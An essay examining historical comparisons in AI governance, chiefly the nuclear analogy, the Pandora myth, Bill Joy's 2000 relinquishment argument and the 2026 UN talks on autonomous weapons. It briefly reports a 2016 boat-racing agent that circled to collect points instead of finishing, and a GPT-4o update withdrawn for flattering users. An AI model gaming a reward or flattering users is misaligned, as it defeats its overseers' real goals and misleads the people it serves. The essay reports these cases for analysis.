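# Pandora's Box, Nuclear Knowledge and Other Historical Comparisons in AI Governance

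## The nuclear history behind the comparisons

People debating how to govern artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it to older technologies, most often nuclear weapons. They ask whether inspectors could monitor AI developers as they monitor uranium, what the physicists of the 1940s might have done differently, and whether anyone can take back a discovery. The search for comparisons picked up after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in autumn 2022. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, recall that the program had 100 million users within months and that officials and engineers scrambled for ways to understand it. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, calls the nuclear comparison "ubiquitous" in government rhetoric, policy debate and the press. Analysts have also likened AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials, but in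 her judgement the nuclear comparison appears to have prevailed.

Nuclear comparisons are more influential in discussions of AI governance than in law. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) finds that nuclear models dominate proposals about global catastrophe and international security. The European Union's AI Act and the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, draw instead on product-safety law and ideas about responsible innovation.

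In September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* published a critique of the comparison that opened by listing prominent people who use it. The Azerbaijani news site Minval ran a long Russian version, and Digi24's Romanian account, *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* ("The atomic bomb is not a model for AI governance"), gives the same names: Elon Musk of SpaceX, Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA. The four did not all make the same comparison, and one of them is quoted without an important condition he had attached.

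In both accounts, Musk called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons but made no proposal. Neither account gives a date or an occasion for the remark.

Both accounts say Amodei describes the most powerful AI models as nuclear materials that someone could turn into weapons, but they leave out a condition. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that there "may come a time, perhaps relatively soon" when the most powerful systems look like that. For now, he thinks the best analogy is to cars, airplanes or drugs, and he wants a regulator modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test large models for four risks (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three), and the government could block a release. He adds that policy should not get ahead of the dangers now emerging. The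 accounts also report that he recommends *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* to his staff and has compared himself to Leo Szilard, a physicist of the Manhattan Project, but they don't say where he did so.

Hatz cites *Governance of superintelligence*, a 2023 OpenAI blog post that Altman wrote with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, as the proposal for an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

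At a conference in Washington on 30 June 2026, CIA head Ratcliffe said it would be "not misplaced" to call the capabilities of the most advanced AI models "akin to digital nuclear weapons", according to The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*. The Record's *CIA chief highlights major shifts in agency’s tech approach* has nearly the same words. His reported words are about what the models can do, but a reader of Digi24 could easily conclude that he wants a nuclear-style agency for AI, because it puts him directly after Altman and the IAEA with the phrase "the same comparison". Eighteen days before the speech, Washington had imposed an export control that forced Anthropic to cut off access to its two most powerful models, and one news report described the speech as a tacit defence of that hard line.

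### Analogies, metaphors and recommendations

An argument by analogy compares a familiar case, called the source, with the case under discussion, called the target. Here the source is nuclear weapons and the target is AI. The argument is that because the target shares some of the source's features, it probably shares a further one. Its strength depends on whether the features they are known to share have anything to do with the further one.

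A metaphor presents one thing as another without stating which features they share. "Digital nuclear weapons" can mean that AI models are destructive, that rivals want to steal them, that governments ought to own them, or all three, and no one can check the argument until someone specifies which meaning is intended.

People also change what they are comparing to nuclear technology without saying so. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Amodei compared AI chips to nuclear weapons, as Bloomberg Government's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026) reported. In his essay from the same year, he compares future models to nuclear materials. Customs officers can hold chips at a border, but models are files, so the two comparisons suit different policies. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* instead applies the comparison to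 artificial superintelligence, a system that surpasses humans in every field of thought and does not yet exist.

The most important distinction for policy is between comparisons that describe a danger and those that recommend an institution. In 2023 a large group of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. They asked for the risk to be made a priority, but named no agency, treaty or law. Someone can accept or reject such a statement purely on how bad AI might be. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security centre at Stanford University, disputes this kind of comparison on that ground. It argues that AI looks less like a nuclear war, with its sudden and extreme effects, than like a nuclear winter, in which damage spreads through global systems in ways that are hard to predict.

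Daalder's *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* argues that the time to control AI like nuclear technology is now. It reasons that Amodei, who builds AI, thinks it may come to threaten humanity as weaponizable nuclear material does, and that no private company may build, own or sell a nuclear weapon. If Amodei is right about the danger, this is a strong case for drastic action, and anyone who would leave the companies alone has to justify that. It is a weaker case for nuclear-style controls in particular. Inspectors can account for uranium because it is a physical material that a state has to mine and process in large plants, not because it is dangerous. To justify applying the same method to AI, one has to show that AI shares the features that make the method work.

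A comparison that warns of danger can lead to a proposal for an institution within a single conversation. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* describes an exchange in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was compared to a scientist haunted by his creation. Hassabis did not explicitly endorse the comparison, but he responded by calling for an international institution to govern AI, with the IAEA as the guiding example.

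### Nuclear chronology, 1938 to 1970

Most of the comparisons draw on about thirty years of history.

- 1938: Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that neutrons could split the uranium atom. Physicists soon saw that each split, or fission, might release enough neutrons to split further atoms, in a chain reaction of enormous energy.
- 1942–1945: The United States, with British and Canadian help, ran the Manhattan Project, a secret wartime programme to build a bomb. Most of the money went into plants for making fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium without which a nuclear weapon cannot work.
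- July 1945: The project's scientists set off the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert, in a test with the code name Trinity.
- August 1945: American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and, three days later, a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki.
- 1946: The United States put the Baruch Plan before the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. It would have handed all dangerous nuclear activity to an international body, and the Soviet Union rejected it.
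- 1949: The Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own, which ended the American monopoly after four years.
- 1957: Governments founded the IAEA, four years after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech had offered nuclear technology to countries that would forgo its use for weapons. The agency promotes peaceful uses and runs safeguards: the declarations, material accounts and inspections by which it checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.
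- 1970: The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force. It recognises five nuclear-armed states (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China), while the other members give up nuclear weapons and accept safeguards. Nine states have such weapons today.

The policy that a nuclear comparison suggests for AI depends on which period the speaker has in mind. Between 1938 and 1945 scientists knew that a bomb was possible in theory but did not yet have one. Hatz observes that studies of this period implicitly liken it to the present, when researchers expect far more powerful AI but have not built it. Others see the Manhattan Project as something to repeat. Gibbons cites the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, whose 2024 report to Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to advanced AI, and Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, who in February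 2025 called the present race "Manhattan Project 2". Altman's proposal instead starts from 1957, with an inspectorate to hold everyone back. Nuclear history thus offers precedents both for that policy and for a nearly opposite one, a crash programme to get there first.

AI also differs from the Manhattan Project in who does the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a roundtable of more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and philanthropy, held in Washington that February. Participants often compared AI with nuclear weapons, and the organisers called the analogy "informative and incomplete". They saw the two efforts' spending as similar in kind, though not in size: under $50 billion for the Manhattan Project (presumably in today's prices, since it cost about $2 billion at the time) and over $400 billion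 in current investment in AI data centres. But the American government led the bomb work and controlled the results, whereas private companies pay for most AI research and aim it at commercial uses. The participants concluded that the government has limited means of steering the technology directly.

Nuclear technology and AI are both dual-use, meaning they can serve peaceful or harmful purposes, and speakers mention this similarity most readily. According to AI Frontiers, Bill Gates relied on it in 2019 when he called the two rare cases of technologies "that are both promising and dangerous". The similarity is real, but AI also shares it with aircraft and medicines, which Amodei prefers as comparisons.

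### How developers make an AI model

A model like the one behind ChatGPT starts as code for a neural network, a very large calculation with billions of adjustable numbers that are initially random. Engineers run text through the network and have it predict each next word or fragment of a word. A training procedure compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. After trillions of fragments, the predictions are good, and further training on example answers and graded tasks turns the network into a useful assistant. This process requires ideas and code, many of them published; skilled staff, who know from practice which choices work and how to rescue a training run that goes wrong; data, including text and images; and compute, which means processing power and the chips that supply it, many thousands of them running for weeks or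 months. The result is a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. A model has open weights when its developer publishes the file for anyone to download.

People already dispute how hard the recipe is to follow. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) argues that nobody can stop or even substantially slow the technology, partly because the formula is so simple that powerful AI emerges almost "spontaneously" once someone combines suitable data with enough computing power. Those are two of the four ingredients. Experience gives him some support, since his policy essay points to more than a decade of evidence that capability rises predictably with computing power. But if unpublished methods and practised staff matter as much as chips, the formula is less simple than he suggests, and a government or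 rival company with plenty of hardware could lag for some time.

### What researchers have taken from the nuclear record

Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, reviewed the literature comparing AI with nuclear technology. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then checked their reference lists for more. She included works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, which she defined broadly enough to cover Cold War arms races and the history of nuclear institutions. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging seriously with a nuclear case or theory, works that made no recommendation, and works limited to extending existing treaties to particular AI applications such as weapons. This left 43 works.

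These rules suit her purpose of collecting lessons, but they would exclude a writer who calls the comparison worthless in a few pages and recommends nothing. The 43 works include plenty of criticism, and their number shows that the analogy has been productive for researchers, but not what share of experts find it convincing.

Hatz sorts the works by the problem they address. One group covers the early development and governance of a transformative technology. These works use the discovery of fission, the attempts at secrecy and the first plans for control to examine how societies cope with an invention whose consequences are still uncertain. Another group covers international security and strategy, and takes its ideas about arms races, deterrence and stopping the spread of weapons from the Cold War. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", for example, is modelled on Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme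 and named after it. It combines domestic regulation of the most advanced AI, wide sharing of its benefits, and restrictions on essential inputs for states that stay outside. A further group covers international institutions and agreements, and most often uses the IAEA as a model, followed by arms control treaties.

The remaining problem area is domestic safety regulation, where the comparison is with nuclear power stations. A reactor is a civilian product with an operator, a licence and an insurer, so much of the usual objection that AI is not a weapon does not apply. Wasil and colleagues borrow from reactor regulation the principle of "affirmative safety", under which a developer must show beforehand that certain risks stay below a set threshold, so the regulator does not have to prove harm. Trout looks at nuclear liability law, which typically makes the plant's operator liable for an accident,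 caps the amount, and requires insurance or a government indemnity. Ortega draws on accident reporting in nuclear power and aviation and suggests that AI developers settle in advance which events they must report. Hatz finds these writers quite optimistic, though they tend to recommend adapting the nuclear rules because an AI model's workings are opaque and its safety goals can be ambiguous. In one such adaptation, private auditors would examine a company's management and security under public oversight, while a public body would run the safety-critical model tests itself.

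## Pandora's box in myth and in warnings about robots and AI

People who compare AI to nuclear weapons often also call it a Pandora's box, warning that somebody is about to let out harms that nobody can put back. The original Greek story differs from the modern saying, and some of the differences affect what a warning about AI should recommend.

### Hesiod's jar

The oldest surviving versions of the Pandora myth come from the poet Hesiod, who worked around 700 BC. In *Works and Days*, the Titan Prometheus steals fire from the gods and gives it to men. Zeus takes revenge with a gift. He orders Hephaestus, the smith of the gods, to mix earth with water and shape a young woman. Athena teaches her to weave, Aphrodite makes her desirable, and Hermes gives her a voice and a deceitful character. Hermes names her Pandora, because all the gods had a share in the gift, and delivers her to Prometheus's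 brother Epimetheus. Prometheus had told his brother never to accept anything from Zeus, but Epimetheus accepts her and understands his mistake only afterward.

Pandora then lifts the lid of a large jar. Until then, men had lived without disease or hard labour. Afterwards countless miseries roam the earth, and diseases come silently because Zeus has taken away their voices. Only *elpis*, usually translated as hope, is still under the rim when she puts the lid back. Hesiod does not explain where the jar came from, nor does he say that Pandora was curious or that anyone had forbidden her to open it.

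Scholars have never agreed on why hope stays in the jar. Pandora may have saved it for people to use, as in a larder, or locked it away from them, as in a prison. The Greek word can also mean the expectation of something bad, in which case the closed lid spares people from knowing what is coming. In *Prometheus Bound*, a play traditionally attributed to Aeschylus, Prometheus similarly stops mortals from foreseeing their doom by giving them blind hopes. In a version by the later fable-writer Babrius, the jar held good things instead, which flew back to the gods when a man opened it.

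Hesiod calls the container a *pithos*, a storage jar for wine, oil or grain that could stand as tall as a person. It became a box in 1508, when the Dutch scholar Erasmus retold the story in his collection of proverbs and called it a *pyxis*, a small container with a lid. In his version Epimetheus, not Pandora, lifts the lid. In *Pandora's Box* (1956), Dora and Erwin Panofsky traced the change from jar to box and suggested that Erasmus had confused Pandora with Psyche, who opens a box against advice in a Roman novel.

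Adrienne Mayor, a historian of ancient science at Stanford University, is more interested in how Pandora was made. Her book *Gods and Robots* (2018) collects ancient stories about artificial beings, including Pandora's. Hephaestus, who also built the bronze giant Talos, makes Pandora to Zeus's specification for a single mission among humans. Mayor has likened her to an AI agent. Mayor takes the lesson of the story to be the contrast between the brothers Prometheus ("forethought"), who considers what a gift from a hostile maker might do, and Epimetheus ("afterthought"), who finds out only after accepting it.

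This reading blames Epimetheus for taking in an artificial being without checking it, which suggests a policy of inspection before acceptance, closer to the aviation-style testing that Amodei wants for AI models. The popular reading blames Pandora's curiosity and suggests that people should inquire less. Hesiod only partly supports blaming Epimetheus. He ends the episode by saying that nobody can escape the mind of Zeus, and Prometheus ends up in chains despite his forethought. Hesiod was also explaining why men have to work and, in his *Theogony*, why they have to live with women, whom he considered a punishment.

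### Four claims in one image

Anyone who calls AI a Pandora's box makes four claims: that a single act releases the harm, that nobody knows beforehand what is inside, that nobody can undo the release, and that whoever opened the box is to blame. Any one of these claims can be true even if the others are false.

The idea of a single opening fits some AI releases much better than others. OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the full model for fear of misuse. It released progressively larger versions until it published the full model that November, and its staff looked for abuse along the way and reported no strong evidence of it. Companies that run a model on their own servers have even more control, because they can start with a few testers and change the model before admitting more people. Publishing a model's weights looks most like opening the box. In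 February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the files on a public forum.

Developers test models before release and often publish the results, so they know a good deal about the contents, but not everything. Kojima and colleagues, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), gave arithmetic word problems to a model that OpenAI already offered to customers, and added the sentence "Let's think step by step". On one set of problems, the share of correct answers rose from 17.7% to 78.7% without any change to the model. A safety test without that sentence would have badly underestimated the model's abilities, so "unknown contents" is a fair, if exaggerated, description of a model on its release day. The comparison is weaker on the value of the contents. In Hesiod, people would have lost nothing by keeping the lid on,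 except perhaps hope. A model that helps attackers may also help doctors, and withholding it means losing such benefits.

Whether a release is irreversible depends mainly on who holds the weights. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days, after users complained that it flattered them. The American export control on Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that a government can force a withdrawal too. Meta had no such option with LLaMA. It sent copyright notices to get copies taken down, and other copies went on circulating. (Even after a successful withdrawal people still know that such a model can exist, which is the basis of a more general argument about knowledge.)

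Blame is the hardest of the four to carry over from the myth to AI. When a company releases a model from its own servers, everyone knows who released it. After the LLaMA leak, one could blame the anonymous person who posted the files, Meta for sharing them so widely, or the people who later misused them. Hesiod's account doesn't settle who is to blame either, because Pandora opens the jar, but Zeus planned the whole thing and had her made for the purpose. A modern speaker who blames only the person who opened the jar leaves out Zeus's role.

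### The genie, the golem and the sorcerer's apprentice

Speakers often treat the genie in the bottle as another name for Pandora's box. In the best-known version, from the *Arabian Nights*, a fisherman breaks the seal on a jar and releases a genie who has sworn to kill whoever frees him. The fisherman says he cannot believe that so large a creature ever fitted inside, and when the genie climbs back in to prove it, he seals the jar. The tale therefore contradicts the saying that came from it, that nobody can put the genie back in the bottle.

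In other stories about magical servants, the danger is obedience. In Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (1797), a pupil enchants a broom to carry water and then cannot remember the word that stops it. He splits it with an axe, and both halves carry water. The golem of Jewish legend, a clay figure that a rabbi brings to life with a sacred word, also floods a house in some versions because nobody told it when to stop. In W. W. Jacobs's crueller story *The Monkey's Paw* (1902), a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation after factory machinery kills their son.

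Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, used these tales to explain how automation could go wrong. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964) he called the machine the modern counterpart of the golem, and wrote that magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". He had already applied this point to nuclear war in a 1960 article in *Science*. A machine that learned military strategy by playing war games might win on points at the cost of national survival if the rules for scoring a victory differed from what the country really wanted. Wiener also worried that a machine could act so fast that the damage would be done before a human noticed anything wrong.

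Engineers have since run into small versions of this problem. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that earning points would go along with finishing the race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. Although its boat caught fire and crashed into others, the program scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the course.

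These stories suggest a different remedy from Pandora's. The apprentice needed a better instruction and a way to stop the broom. His master has both, and ends the flood with a few words when he gets home. The rabbi can likewise stop the golem by taking away the word of life. Wiener's tales therefore support work on how developers specify goals and keep the ability to interrupt a system. They give little reason to suppress a field of research, since ignorance would not have made anyone in them safer. But the person giving the orders in these tales means well, so Pandora's jar is a better comparison for the fear that terrorists will use a powerful model.

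### Joy's case for relinquishment

The engineer Bill Joy made the fullest argument built on Pandora's box in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay for the magazine *Wired*. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. He dates his unease to a 1998 conversation in a hotel bar with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with robots.

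1. The twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction were hard to make. A nuclear weapon required, "at least for a time", raw materials that were practically unobtainable and information that governments guarded closely. Biological and chemical weapons tended to need large programmes. Most of the work went on in government laboratories.
2. Genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (which here means building things molecule by molecule) will need neither rare materials nor large plants. Knowledge will be enough, so individuals and small groups will be able to cause disasters. Joy calls this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".
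3. The products of these fields can copy themselves. A bomb goes off once, but one robot or one engineered organism can become many.
4. Companies are developing them almost exclusively, for profit and in competition with each other.
5. Defences will come too late or be as dangerous as the threat. Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology, had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, and Joy replies that it might attack the biosphere.
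6. "Ideas can't be put back in a box". Nobody has to mine or refine them, as one does uranium or plutonium, and anyone can copy them.
7. People must therefore stop before the ideas are out. Joy calls this relinquishment, and means by it limits on the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

To show how much is at stake, he cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity a better than even chance of surviving. These are personal judgements, and the argument doesn't depend on them.

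Relinquishment depends on nearly everyone taking part. If a small group with the right knowledge can build a catastrophic device, the danger remains even if most countries and companies give up the technology, and the people Joy fears are the ones most likely to ignore a limit. He acknowledges that verification would be hard. He says nuclear work in 1945 was simpler to monitor because commercial and military uses were fairly easy to separate and inspectors could measure radioactivity. The uses of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics can't be separated that way. He wants a system of verification like the one for biological weapons "but on an unprecedented scale", covering computer networks as well as laboratories, with new protection for trade secrets, an oath for scientists and engineers, and people willing to blow the whistle even if it harms them personally.

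The biological precedent is weaker than he suggests. He calls America's decision to give up biological weapons a "shining example", but the treaty that followed in 1972 had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly kept its weapons programme, and talks on adding inspections collapsed the year after his essay appeared.

Joy also wavers about whether the box opens at a single moment. He writes that the new Pandora's boxes are "almost open" and that a last chance to take control is approaching. Elsewhere he says that the danger builds up through a series of small advances, each sensible in itself. If he is right about the small advances, there will never be a point at which a reasonable person would refuse to go on, so it is very hard to say when relinquishment should begin.

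### Joy's use of Oppenheimer

Joy takes his main historical lesson from J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, where the Manhattan Project designed its bombs. The project began out of fear that Germany would build a bomb. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, some physicists thought the work should perhaps stop. Oppenheimer argued for continuing because he thought the United Nations, soon to be founded, should know about atomic weapons beforehand. Joy finds this reason a bit strange and thinks it more likely that the project had too much momentum, with the Trinity test only weeks away. The physicists went ahead with the test although they had earlier worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Joy also quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who said that nobody had the courage or the foresight to say no to bombing Japan.

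Joy then describes the failure of the Baruch Plan, the Soviet nuclear test of 1949 and the hydrogen bombs that both sides had by 1955. He complains that serious discussion began too late. The Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs discussed arms control, started in 1957, which he estimates was about fifteen years after they were needed.

This is good evidence that a large project can outlive its purpose, and AI companies with investors and rivals face similar pressures. It gives little support to Joy's claim that ideas can't be put back in a box. By Joy's account, the opportunities disappeared because officials and scientists kept going and because governments distrusted each other. Neither reason concerns how easily knowledge spreads. Individuals could also act differently. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, after learning that Germany had no serious bomb programme,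 and later helped to found Pugwash. His departure did not noticeably slow the project, which suggests that Joy's appeal to personal responsibility would work only if many people acted on it.

Joy thinks his own generation had it easier in one respect than the physicists of the 1940s. The physicists were at war with an enemy who might have got the bomb first, whereas the engineers of 2000 were driven by habit, curiosity and money. This contrast was reasonable in 2000, but it is harder to defend today because American officials describe AI as a race with China.

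### Replies from Brown and Duguid and from Kurzweil

Joy's essay includes a reply to his fears from Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, who told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

John Seely Brown, then chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, published a longer reply within weeks, later reprinted as *Don't Count Society Out*. They accused Joy of tunnel vision for projecting each technology forward from the laboratory as if nothing else would change, when courts, governments, markets, professions and protest movements shape a technology at every stage. Their best example was genetically modified food, whose advance had recently looked unstoppable until public opposition, above all in Europe, forced companies and regulators to reconsider. They added that nanotechnology barely existed beyond the design stage,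 and that robots were nowhere near the independence Joy attributed to them.

Joy could accept the point about food and keep most of his argument. Shoppers and regulators can resist a product that a company has to sell openly, but they have much less influence over someone who builds a pathogen in private, the person his second step is about. Brown and Duguid are more convincing against his fourth step, which treats commerce as something nothing can slow. Companies need customers, insurers and permits, and a government can influence them through all three.

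Kurzweil agreed with Joy about the dangers but not the remedy. He set out his position in essays after 2000 and at length in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argued that giving up whole fields would deprive people of cures and would take something like a totalitarian state to enforce. It would also push the work underground, where the least scrupulous would continue without the responsible researchers who might have built defences. He was willing to give up particular things, such as nanotechnological devices that could replicate in the natural environment, and called this "fine-grained" relinquishment. He cited computer viruses as evidence that defence can keep up, since they copy themselves and spread worldwide but have never destroyed the networks they infect.

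Joy had already partly answered this point by writing that a software virus at worst disables a machine or brings down a network, while a replicator in the physical world could do far more damage. Their main disagreement is over whether defenders can respond in time when the attack is a disease rather than a program, and experience with computers can't settle that. The two men agreed more in practice than their essays suggest. In 2005 they jointly criticised the US government in *The New York Times* for publishing the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

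### Joy's forecasts in 2026

Joy attached dates to some of his expectations, so it is possible to check them.

| Forecast in 2000 | Due | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Molecular electronics, with single molecules as circuit elements, matures and becomes "enormously lucrative" | 2010 | Wrong. Chipmakers stayed with silicon transistors. |
| The breakthrough that makes molecular assemblers possible is "quite likely" | 2020 | Wrong. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. |
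| Machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, in quantity | 2030 | Roughly right, and early, for AI chips. |
| Advances in computing power make an intelligent robot possible | 2030 | Not yet due. Software has come much further than robot bodies, and no robot builds copies of itself from raw materials. |

Joy's forecast was right about the size of the gain in computing power, but only for calculations that use low-precision numbers. A desktop processor of 2000 could do perhaps one to four billion calculations a second. The data-centre chips that companies have used to train AI since about 2022 do a quadrillion or more at low precision. Joy was wrong to expect that the gain would come from molecular electronics.

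His nanotechnology forecasts were the least accurate, and they were the basis for the most frightening passages of the essay, about replicators reducing the biosphere to dust. He gave no date for the engineered plague that he feared most from genetics, and no attacker is known to have used one. He was much more accurate about who would develop the technology. Private companies lead AI development, under the competitive pressure he described.

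Current AI fits his scheme awkwardly. He expected danger from machines that replicate physically and considered copying inside computers a nuisance, yet the most capable AI systems are files, and anyone who has them can copy them in full. His claim that the new technologies would need no large facilities is true of copying a model and, to some extent, of running one, but building a frontier model takes enormous data centres.

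### The 2017 letter and the UN talks on autonomous weapons

Campaigners against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, later drew the same contrast with nuclear weapons as Joy had. In 2015, AI and robotics researchers published an open letter through the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. They called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons and argued that, unlike nuclear weapons, these need no costly or hard-to-obtain raw materials and would therefore become cheap and common.

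In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries wrote to the governments that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. The signers included Musk and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. Near the end they wrote: "Once this Pandora's box is opened, it will be hard to close." They asked governments to find ways to prevent an arms race and protect civilians. They did not use the word "ban", though newspapers reported that they had demanded an outright ban.

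"Hard to close" is a much weaker claim than Joy's "Once they are out, they are out", and easier to defend. The founders were also worried about something different. Joy wanted to keep ideas from getting out, while the founders wanted to keep armies from building and using the weapons. Their companies were selling the underlying technology and had no intention of giving it up. Governments can restrict the building and use of weapons after the knowledge is public, though this gets harder as more armies come to rely on them. The same treaty had banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army used them widely.

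Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons under the treaty since 2014, and a formal group of experts first met in November 2017. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* reports that by 2026 the group's task was to agree by consensus on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", meaning without deciding whether it would be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported that 42 states had said they were ready to begin negotiations on the group's draft text. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

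The decision fell to a review conference in Geneva that November. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Any one of the treaty's 128 member countries can block an agreement, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Russia objected to the agenda on the opening day, and the United States then proposed five more years of discussion about optional guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026). *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Politico report that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept observers out, so delegates had to talk informally. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and the United States also resisted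 binding rules. France suggested combining binding and non-binding parts.

At 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, negotiators announced a compromise. The member countries will "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, and the experts will recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had asked for binding rules within a year, regretted the outcome and pointed out that 163 states at the UN General Assembly in October had called for negotiations. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), said governments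 had merely agreed to go on talking "while these weapons enable atrocities".

Both old arguments reappeared around the conference. Cordula Droege, who directs the Red Cross committee's work on international law, warned that without regulation it would become much harder to force the genie back into the bottle, according to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), a Hungarian report of an interview in *The Guardian*. Like the founders in 2017, she did not say it would be impossible. She wants a treaty with a few absolute limits, above all on machines that target human beings, rather than a ban on every autonomous weapon. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute made Joy's comparison, telling KPBS that these weapons are "not like nuclear weapons in that they're inaccessible", because individuals and criminal groups can buy or even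 build some of them. If she is right, a treaty between states would restrain armies, but part of the problem would be left to the police and to controls on sales. The treaty would still be worth having, since armies can field far more of these weapons.

Sources disagree about how far the box is open. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (August 2026) stated that armies were already deploying autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine, but that states still had time. In the ABC News report, activists describe a few cases in which drones struck targets independently, but no widespread use. KPBS describes the drones now killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as semi-autonomous, with humans controlling them remotely. The founders wrote in 2017 that governments did not have long to act, but did not say what would count as too late. Nine years later, campaigners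 can still give nearly the same warning, and governments that prefer to wait can reply that the last deadline passed without the predicted catastrophe. Governments would find it harder to delay if the warning were tied to a count, such as the number of armies fielding weapons that can choose human targets on their own.

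## The argument that discovered knowledge cannot be recalled

Joy wrote in 2000 that ideas can't be put back in a box, repeating an argument people had made about nuclear weapons for decades. The argument is that governments can ban a weapon and scrap every example of it, but they can't destroy the knowledge of how to make it, so sooner or later somebody will make it again. This argument has several steps, and nuclear history provides evidence about each, though people who make the argument usually treat it as too obvious to need defending.

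### From Oppenheimer to Thatcher

In *Physics in the Contemporary World* (1948), the text of a lecture from the previous year, Oppenheimer wrote one of the most quoted lines about nuclear knowledge: "the physicists have known sin; and this is a knowledge which they cannot lose". He meant knowledge of sin, with an echo of Adam and Eve, and was not addressing whether a government could get rid of bomb designs. He was describing physicists who felt responsible for suggesting the bomb and making it work, and who had seen its use expose the inhumanity of modern war. Time's *Science Expiation* treated the lecture as a frank admission of guilt.

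He did make the claim about scientific knowledge eight years later, when he wrote in *Science and Our Times* (1956), "What we have learned will not easily be lost". He argued that knowledge neglected by one civilisation tends to survive in another, as it did during Europe's dark ages, and that the powers it brings are too attractive for people to give up the sciences. Later versions of the argument often don't distinguish between the survival of knowledge and people's desire for the powers it brings.

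The Swiss playwright Friedrich Dürrenmatt dramatized the claim in *The Physicists* (1962). The physicist Möbius has made discoveries that could destroy humanity, so he pretends to be mad and hides in a private asylum. Two fellow patients are also physicists, sent by rival powers to recruit him. He tells them he has burned his papers and persuades them that all three must stay locked up. Then the head of the asylum, who really is mad, reveals that she copied the papers long ago and that her company is already exploiting them. Möbius concludes that what has once been thought cannot be taken back. His failure shows something narrower, that one man acting alone could not keep his discoveries secret. In notes printed with the play, Dürrenmatt wrote that only everyone together can solve what concerns everyone, which is closer to an argument for international control than against it.

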